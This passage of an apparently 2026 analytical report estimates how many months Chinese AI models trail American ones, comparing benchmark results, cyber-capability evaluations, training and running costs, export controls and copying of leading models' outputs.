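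A serious configuration error is unlikely, because CAISI ran V4 on DeepSeek's recommended settings with the maximum amount of reasoning and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The limits on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are a more plausible problem. On tasks that require many steps, CAISI capped tokens at a weighted total of 500,000 for one programming benchmark and a million for another, so a model that reasons at greater length may run out before it finishes. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on the first of these benchmarks tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of such limits. An equal budget is a fair way to compare what two models achieve with the same resources, but it may underestimate what the less efficient one could do with more.

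### Public and private tests

V4 came much closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones. On three mathematics competitions, whose questions are public, V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Comparing results on the mathematics tests and PortBench does not establish that DeepSeek trained V4 on the mathematics questions, because the mathematics tests have become so easy that no strong model can stand out on them, and PortBench requires quite different skills. A comparison within software engineering is fairer. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of real programming problems, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. The gap was therefore seven percentage points on the public test and 34 on PortBench, which is private.

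But GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, scored almost the same as V4 on both tests, with 73% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on the private PortBench. Both companies may have trained on problems similar to the public ones, or PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest. Either way, the PortBench results give good reason to think the gap is larger than DeepSeek's benchmarks implied, but they are weak evidence that DeepSeek did anything OpenAI did not.

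V4 also trailed on the other held-out test, the non-public version of the abstract puzzle set ARC-AGI-2. It scored 46%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

### What people prefer

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, measures the gap by people's preferences rather than by correct answers. Visitors to a website called Arena compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into ratings. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the figures from the 2026 edition. DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4% in February 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7%. The AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", although on this measure it was several times larger than a year before.

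Percentages are a poor measure of the gaps between these ratings, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the 2.7% lead would become 1.6%. The difference in points is more useful. A 400-point lead means tenfold odds, as on CAISI's scale, but here they are the odds of winning a vote. A lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, so voters would prefer Opus about 56 times in 100. In February 2025 they would have preferred o1 about 51 times in 100.

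This gap is much smaller than the one CAISI found for V4, probably because most people ask for things that any good model can do, and few voters can check a difficult proof or a long program. A preference gap shows how different the models seem in ordinary use, so it can stay small even when one model is much better at hard tasks.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead was gone

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, prompted the strongest claims that China had caught up. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of these American models had been out for seven weeks. K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ratings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* took this as a sign that the eight-month lead might have collapsed.

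Moonshot's choice of benchmarks favoured certain skills. Scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which the model carries out a series of actions. None tested hacking or the handling of very long documents, and few tested serious mathematics. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned K3 to benchmarks, somewhat weakening its performance elsewhere.

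Even independent indexes disagreed about how far K3 trailed. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. The two indexes weight skills differently. Agent tasks and short programming problems, K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, while Epoch AI's index also reflected K3's poor results in advanced mathematics. Scaling01 therefore reads the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch AI's as a measure of general ability.

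The choice of index affects the forecast even more. Scaling01 extended each country's trend and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's. Extending a trend that far is risky with either index.

The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months also understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only the dates of the American models that scored just below and just above K3. K3's score was a preliminary estimate of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. K3 would have been roughly seven months behind at the bottom of that interval, since OpenAI had passed that level with GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and less than three months behind at the top.

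### Cyber tests

Governments pay particular attention to hacking ability, so it is one of the few fields in which public agencies have measured the gap repeatedly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared leading open-weight models with older closed models on 70 narrow cyber tasks. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Clark reports that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, was closest to Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. CAISI had placed V4 at a similar level on its wider set of tests, so AISI's result offers some support for CAISI's estimate.

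The lag was longer on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. Small weaknesses matter more on long tasks, because one failed step can block everything after it.

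AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 a week after its launch. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the intruder run any code on the victim's machine, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

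On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models had done so in six or seven.

These results suggest that K3 had not erased the American lead, at least in this field. But they come from a small number of tests, and the agencies did not estimate the gap in months. The simulated network also had no defenders. The agencies turned off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores, which was sensible for measuring capability, but the public could not use the models in that form. K3 may have done poorly because copying a leader's answers teaches a model less about hacking than about other skills.

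The lag has since stayed about the same while the models have become more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest. AISI notes that Anthropic has stronger models, and uses Mythos 5 to represent the closed frontier as of June.

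### One model, several lags

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results were as varied as K3's. On the Progress Index, a recently launched measure, it reached the level of an American closed model 93 days after that model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On Epoch AI's index, it was six months behind. The main Chinese releases and the estimates of their lag are as follows:

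| Released | Model | Estimated lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | about 4 months after o1 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | almost 7 months on Epoch AI's index |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months on DeepSeek's choice of tests; 8 months on CAISI's |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 to 2 months on the Artificial Analysis index; 4 to 5 on Epoch AI's |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months on the Progress Index; about 4 on AISI's cyber networks; 6 on Epoch AI's index |

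The estimates for a single model differ by a factor of two to four, which is more than the change from one model to the next, so only results from the same method can show a trend. Epoch AI's index shows little movement between K2 Thinking and K3.1 Pro. Mixing methods can suggest a trend in either direction. Comparing DeepSeek's figure for V4 with Epoch AI's for K3.1 Pro suggests that China is falling behind, while comparing CAISI's figure for V4 with the Progress Index's for K3.1 Pro suggests that it is catching up rapidly.

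K3.1 Pro also changed the gap in some fields and not in others. According to Franzen, it scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests multi-step computer work, up from K3's 13% and slightly above Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, the score rose only from 47% to 52%. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 38% on a scientific version of Terminal-Bench, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68%. Labs can train multi-step computer work directly with reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether the task succeeded. Broad scientific knowledge probably takes longer to acquire.

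Index scores also change after publication. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on Epoch AI's index in the spring and above 162 by October. Such revisions are a normal result of adding tests, but they can be larger than the one-point difference that Epoch AI ignores. Calculations should not mix scores from different versions of an index.

American companies can also trail by this much. EconoTimes reports that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index. Amazon was therefore about six months behind Anthropic, another American company, despite having plenty of money and legal access to the best chips.

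### Models that nobody outside can test

Every lag in the table starts from the day when the public first learned of a model or could use it. Labs finish their models earlier than that. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If both sides hold finished models back, then

actual lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

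If a follower appears to be five months behind, but the leader holds finished models for three months before releasing them and the follower for one, the actual lag is seven months. Scaling01 thinks American labs' more thorough safety tests could add about a month. Outsiders rarely know how long either side holds its models, so they can't correct for this with any confidence.

Changes in how long labs hold finished models before release are a worse problem than long but steady delays, because they can create a false trend. Scaling01 suspected that this had happened with K3. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had probably finished training stronger models that they had not released, partly because of legal uncertainty over dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. If so, part of the apparent catch-up was due to a pause in American releases. Moonshot still deserves credit for K3's scores, which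 don't depend on what its rivals had in reserve.

Whether a withheld model changes the lag depends on how the lag is measured. Scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's index, well above K3. Including it did not change K3's calendar lag, because publicly available American models had already passed K3's level, but it made a large difference to the catch-up time. On the overall Chinese trend, a model equal to Mythos Preview would arrive in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement. The calendar lag on the same trend was about six months.

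### A record low in October and nine months in November

In early October 2026, news reports said the gap between American and Chinese models had fallen to a record low. By late November, other reports were warning of a lag of up to nine months. The two sets of reports used figures that measure different things.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, measures the gap by comparing the top Chinese and American scores on LiveBench, a collection of reasoning, programming and language tasks. The gap had averaged 10–15% in the year to June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It fell from 9% in May to a record low of 6% in June, then to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the scores behind the 3% figure as 81.1 for DeepSeek and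 83.4 for Anthropic.

A 3% gap can understate the difference between models because scores bunch together as they approach 100. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points, about 14% more than the 16.6 missed by Anthropic's. The comparison also covers only the best model from each country. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Most importantly, the percentage doesn't measure how far behind Chinese models are in time. A Chinese model scoring 81 would be a year behind if American models took a year to climb from 81 to 83, but only a month behind if they took a month.

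The nine-month lag is a forecast. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) used the figure in a headline, with the word "may". *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), traces it to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. In internal discussions in October, researchers at DeepSeek put Chinese models three to six months behind, and thought the lag could grow to nine if American labs completely stopped others from training on their models' outputs. Dan Wang's November estimate of six to nine months is a separate judgement about the current lag, and it is higher than most of the year's measurements.

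Chinese models could therefore be 3% behind on LiveBench and three to six months behind in general, while also being at risk of falling nine months behind. The DeepSeek researchers' estimate of the current gap is more believable than most company statements because they were not speaking to the public and gave a less favourable figure than DeepSeek's published benchmarks implied. Their range of three to six months overlaps with AISI's four to seven and includes Epoch AI's six.

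Their forecast implies that Chinese labs depend heavily on American models. In the simplified spillover model, if the lag doubles from 4.5 months to nine while the follower's own research continues as before, the follower's rate of learning from the leader has halved. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that this dependence matters more than the current lag, at least when deciding whether American labs can risk slowing down. They distinguish capabilities that Chinese labs would have anyway from those they owe to American models and chips.

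There are early signs of a slowdown. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing sources, that Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. One source blamed better American safeguards against copying for part of the delay, and said that new limits on renting American chips abroad could push the release into 2027. On November 23 Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing, much smaller model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If a lab is five months behind on each release day, that change would increase its lag just before the next release from 11 months to 17. The national lag would grow by less if DeepSeek, Alibaba or another Chinese lab released a better model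 in the meantime.

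## Records of what catching up costs

A claim that a lab built its model cheaply can refer to the cost of the final training run, the experiments before it, the chips, or running the model for users. These costs overlap, because a lab that rents chips pays for them through its runs. Adding the price of a data centre to the cost of the runs done there would count the same hardware twice.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

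The most quoted cost figure in the field is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, the base model for R1. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounted for $5.3 million of the total. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at another $294,000. A specialist that starts from someone else's open-weight base model pays only for this last stage, which was about a twentieth of DeepSeek's combined cost.

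Both figures cover only final training runs. DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that it had left out the cost of earlier research and experiments. The figures also exclude salaries, data and the cost of serving users, and the rent is hypothetical because DeepSeek had its own chips.

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies alleged that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had trained on the outputs of American models, and that this let DeepSeek understate its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Even if the accusations are true, DeepSeek's count of chip-hours could be correct, but the reported cost would omit what an American lab had spent to create the skills that DeepSeek copied.

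A rough check supports the $5.6 million for what it covers. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a run from its size:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including the training of V3, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. An H800 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 15% to 35% of that speed, and an hour of its use costs $1.50 to $3, the training costs between $5 million and $22 million. DeepSeek's total of $5.9 million is near the bottom of that range, which is plausible because DeepSeek trained V3 in a low-precision number format that gets more speed out of each chip.

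Estimates of the whole programme are much less certain. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of research compute as those at MiniMax or Z.ai, the total including experiments would be between $26 million and $48 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Those servers last for years, and DeepSeek shared them with its parent, a hedge fund.

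| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final run of V3 | $5.6 million |
| Final runs of V3 and R1 | $5.9 million |
| The same with experiments, at MiniMax's or Z.ai's proportions | $26–48 million |
| Servers, as SemiAnalysis estimated | $1.6 billion |

All of these could be right, and a rival that budgeted $6 million to repeat DeepSeek's work would soon run out of money. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, made a similar point about the reported $4.6 million cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking. He said that the number was not official and that the true cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments were a major part of it (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

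### The discount for waiting

R1 also appears to have taken about a tenth as much compute to train as o1. Epoch AI estimates that o1 took 4 × 10^25 operations, but calls this a speculative guess. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute.

Some of that difference comes from training later, because better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that this requirement halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. More recently, Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, which is a year older (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That would be a halving about every nine months, though it is one company's account of its own design.

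With a halving time of *h* months, a follower that waits *t* months needs 2^(−*t*/*h*) of the original compute. The saving on the final run is then:

| Wait | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 56% | 41% | 26% |
| 12 months | 81% | 65% | 45% |

At the middle rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $59 million in six months and $35 million in a year. DeepSeek released V3 about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. At the same rate, that delay would have cut the compute DeepSeek needed by a factor of 1.8. A further factor of about 5.5 must have come from DeepSeek's own design choices, from what it learned of other labs' work, or from an error in the guess about o1.

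Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. To stay six months behind, a follower has to match a run that used 45% of the compute the leader uses now. Six months of better algorithms reduce the compute it needs to 59% of that, or about 27% of the leader's current compute. To stay a year behind, it needs only 7%. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute would therefore trail by about ten months, if it also increased its own compute fivefold every year.

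DeepSeek has increased its training compute, though by much less than that. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report, gives V4 Pro's size as 49 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and its training data as 33 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so V4 Pro needed about 10^25 operations, two and a half times R1's total. On the same assumptions about chips as before, that would cost between $12 million and $55 million. The commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives 104 billion active parameters for K3. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as V4 Pro, it would have needed about twice the compute.

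These runs are still small. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 50 times as many as V4's pretraining. But labs differ a great deal in how much capability they get from the same number of operations. DeepSeek's V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

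### Experiments and the tenfold gap

Stock-exchange filings are the best evidence of what followers spend before the final training run. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. Based on Denain and Wu's figures for the proportion spent on final runs, about $32 million of MiniMax's total and $27 million of Z.ai's went to those runs, leaving $109 million and $189 million for experiments and other research.

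These are shares of spending. Shares of computation would look different, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs mean that experiments get fewer operations from each dollar than a final run does. The filings also treat hardware differently. MiniMax owns no training clusters, as ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* notes, so its cloud bills include the cost of chips. Z.ai owns some equipment, but its $216 million covers only payments to outside providers.

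MiniMax's accounts also provide rare evidence of what a specialised model costs. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training run of Hailuo 02, its video generator, cost around $18 million (range $5 million to $51 million). Video brought in about a third of MiniMax's $53 million revenue in the first nine months of 2025, or roughly $17 million. That one run may therefore have cost about as much as video earned in nine months, before counting experiments or running costs.

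Epoch AI sets the two firms' accounts beside press reports of Anthropic's. All figures are in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research and development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Running models for users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other expenses | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |

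The Chinese figures cover less than a year, so they need scaling up for comparison. At the same monthly rates, MiniMax and Z.ai would together have spent about $620 million on compute over a full year. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, about 11 times as much, which matches Epoch AI's finding that it spent over ten times as much as both combined. Anthropic's spending was only about seven times theirs for research compute, but about 39 times theirs for running models. The two firms are rivals and don't pool their budgets, so each has a larger research gap to close than the combined figure suggests. Z.ai spent about an eleventh as much as Anthropic on research compute, and MiniMax less than a twentieth.

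The figures have weaknesses, but none large enough to reduce a tenfold gap to a twofold one. Anthropic's come from a late-year projection reported by The Information. Doubling Z.ai's half-year spending probably understates its annual total, since its spending was growing. Epoch AI's $142 million for MiniMax covers nine months, while Denain and Wu's $141 million covers those months and the quarter before. Either the two calculations define research compute differently or one is slightly off.

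Relative to revenue, following cost much more than leading. Anthropic spent 91 cents on research compute for each dollar of revenue, while MiniMax spent $2.70 and Z.ai $6.80. Both followers have had to keep raising money. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) describes their plans to list on the Chinese mainland, only months after listing in Hong Kong, to help pay for computing, training and expansion abroad.

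American spending has since grown sharply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and has been quadrupling its spending each year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The $2 billion that Moonshot raised in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026) would have covered Anthropic's compute for less than three weeks. Some followers have more money, such as ByteDance, which obtained a $30 billion loan in September, according to a briefing published beside The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at only about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

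### When efficiency helps the follower more

In April 2026, Epoch AI argued that whether clever engineering can make up for a small budget depends on who else benefits from it. Efficiency helps a follower catch up only to the extent that the leader doesn't share in it. For example, a leader might have 100 units of compute and a follower ten. If the follower finds a method that makes compute go 2.5 times as far and keeps it to itself, the effective gap falls from tenfold to fourfold. If the leader adopts the method too, the gap is tenfold again.

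A follower might get such an advantage by inventing methods faster. Epoch AI accepts that a shortage of chips pushes labs towards efficient designs, and that a risky idea costs more to try in a leader's enormous runs. It still expects the leaders to invent more, because testing ideas at scale takes compute, some ideas help mainly in large runs, and the leaders can outbid followers for researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI also points out that Google and OpenAI developed the transformer (the design behind today's language models), scaling laws and reasoning models. But these companies also had many of the field's best researchers and an early start, so it's hard to say whether compute mattered most.

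Followers can also copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders learn from other labs too. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, much sooner than any Chinese lab released one. Innovation economists have found that when other firms in a field raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2–3%. Epoch AI doubts that an effect of this size could offset a tenfold gap, although market value is a very indirect measure of what a lab has learned.

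K3 shows how quickly followers share the methods behind their savings. Moonshot attributed its 2.5-fold gain to changes in how the model relates words to one another and passes information between layers, and it published the details along with some of the code. Several of K3's components build on DeepSeek's published designs. By publishing, the Chinese labs in effect pool their research, which partly makes up for their small individual budgets. But American labs can read the same reports while keeping their own methods private. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the training data for its own model.

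The remaining route is training on a leader's outputs, which Epoch AI considers the most promising because the leader gains nothing from it. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

A follower six months behind needs about 27% of the leader's training compute. If it has only 10%, it must be getting about 2.7 times as much from each operation as the leader did at the same date. That multiple is 1.9 if the compute needed for a given result halves every five months, and 3.3 if it halves every 14. By this rough test, the measured lags require some advantage that leaders don't share, but copying outputs might be enough to provide one that large. The calculation assumes that the tenfold gap in total compute also holds for training runs, which may not be true of every lab.

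Events since April fit the argument fairly well. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, SemiAnalysis called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" days before K3's release. K3, from a company of about 300 people, came closer to the frontier than many expected. It still fell short of the best American models, so SemiAnalysis was right about the frontier itself.

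### Export controls and Chinese chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It later eased the rules for Nvidia's H200, but Brookings notes that China then limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A Chinese lab may therefore be unable to get chips it can afford.

The compute shortage limits final training runs less than it limits everything else. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, pretraining V4 Pro would take about eight million H800-hours, which 10,000 chips could do in five weeks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, so its whole fleet could do the same work in about five hours. A lab with 10,000 chips can complete one such run, but it can't run dozens of large experiments at the same time. Serving customers also takes compute, and after K3's release Moonshot had to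 pause new subscriptions because it didn't have enough.

Chinese chips relieve some of this pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, claimed to have trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on domestic processors. Epoch AI studied more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese companies and found that the companies still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. Supply is also tight. The Dutch company ASML has restricted sales of its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). DeepSeek planned a major order of Huawei chips in September 2026, but The Information warned that component shortages could delay delivery. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's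 Colossus 2, the world's largest.

Using worse chips can wipe out the savings from waiting. If a domestic chip gives half as much useful computing per dollar as the Nvidia chip it replaces, every run costs twice as much. At the middle rate of progress, algorithms take eight months to improve enough to bring the cost back down.

Other cheap inputs help less. *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) mentions low engineering salaries, at about $57,000 a year, and provinces that halve the price of electricity for some data centres. But staff made up only 15% of MiniMax's expenses and 23% of Z.ai's. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even a subsidy that halved the entire operating cost would save only about 5% of the total cost over five years.

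Export controls also restrict the use of models less than their training. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that efficient open models let Chinese industry use AI, and collect data from that use, with less need for the best chips. Epoch AI expects the controls to keep the gap in frontier training from narrowing much for two or three years, but is far less sure after that.

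### What it costs to run the models

A follower can be far behind on training budgets and still sell its model for less. CAISI, which placed V4 eight months behind the frontier, also compared its price with that of an American model. It excluded models that did much worse on public tests or cost much more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI then compared what each model cost to run on the tasks both solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive.

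The prices that the two developers charged in April 2026 explain why the results vary:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, which the provider has stored | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 costs more than twice as much for new input but only a fifth as much for repeated input. Long agent tasks consist largely of repeated input because the model rereads its earlier work at each step. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a biology project run largely by AI agents, in which 98% of the 75 billion tokens that went through DeepSeek's service were repeated input.

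CAISI's comparison is sensible for a buyer who wants a model of V4's ability. The common impression that Chinese models cost a small fraction of what American ones do comes from comparing them with the strongest American models, so CAISI's comparison does not support it. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens at its release, and Claude Fable 5 cost $50. On Moonshot's own programming benchmark, K3 scored four points below Fable 5 at 38% of the cost. K3's price per output token was 30% of Fable 5's, so it probably used more tokens to do the work.

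Prices are also an uncertain guide to costs. V4's output price was $3.48 in CAISI's comparison, $0.87 in Fortune's July report, and later $3.96 at busy hours and half that at other times. DeepSeek's costs can't have changed that much in a few months. The model's design is better evidence. With a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed, and a tenth of the memory for storing earlier text. Such savings are particularly valuable to a lab that is short of chips.

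The accounts contain little evidence that followers earn better margins than leading labs. MiniMax spent 72 cents of each dollar of revenue on running its models, while Anthropic spent 60. Z.ai spent only 33, but it also sells installations on customers' own machines, where the customers pay for the computing. Publishing a model's parameters likewise shifts the expense of running it to whoever downloads it, but the developer loses most of the income from that use.

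### Research by the leaders' own models

Running costs have begun to affect the pace of research, because labs use their own models to write code and run experiments. A leading lab can use its best model for this work before releasing it, and has the chips to run many more copies than a follower can. In April, Epoch AI thought the resulting gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to grow.

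METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. This is stronger evidence than a company's own claims, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only one company and only tasks with a clear measure of success. OpenAI seems to be moving in the same direction. Its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI.

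Followers can also use AI in research at low cost. Using DeepSeek's models for the month-long biology campaign cost about $3,300 at list prices, slightly less than the $4,040 for chip time. But a lab whose agents propose ten times as many experiments needs the compute to run them, so the tenfold gap still puts followers at a disadvantage.

How acceleration affects the lag depends on how much of it followers can match. In the simplified spillover model, doubling only the leader's pace pushed a five-month lag towards 7.5 months. If the follower's research also doubles its pace, the lag stays at five months, but the follower's models would be twice as far behind in capability because each month brings twice as much progress.

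## Experiments and disclosures on copying the leaders

A follower can copy a leader by rebuilding its method from public clues or by training its own model on answers from the leader's model. Rebuilding takes skilled researchers and enough compute for trial and error. Training on answers saves much of that work, but the leader can cut off access to its model.

### Rebuilding a method from public clues

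RoseTTAFold is the best-measured case of rebuilding a leading lab's system. Within seven months, its academic developers had scored about 80 out of 100 on proteins from CASP14, a 2020 contest in predicting protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 scored 90. DeepMind published its full method and code in July 2021, so it's unclear how long others would have taken to close the remaining gap from clues alone.

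The academics also benefited from knowing that the problem could be solved. Suppose a lab thinks there is an even chance that an approach can work, and that if it can, each serious attempt has a 30% chance of success. After five failures, the lab should think there is only a 14% chance that the approach works and about a 4% chance that its next attempt will succeed, so giving up would be reasonable. A rival that has seen someone else succeed still has a 30% chance on its next attempt, even after five failures of its own. It can also justify putting far more people and chips on the problem from the start. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one showed it was possible.

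Reasoning models spread even faster than AlphaFold 2's method. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it disclosed that reinforcement learning and longer thinking had improved results, but it gave few details and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Even so, several other labs released reasoning models within months. They had an advantage over the protein researchers because they already had strong language models and only needed to add a stage of training.

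DeepSeek's R1, the best-known of these models, may not have been rebuilt entirely from public clues. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, recounts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around its restrictions to obtain o1's hidden reasoning and training on it. DeepSeek developed at least part of R1's training method itself, including the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. R1's four-month lag is therefore good evidence that a follower can move quickly, but not of how quickly one could move using public clues alone.

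### What distillation transfers

In the strict sense of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, a student model learns from a teacher model's full output probabilities. For each token, training reduces

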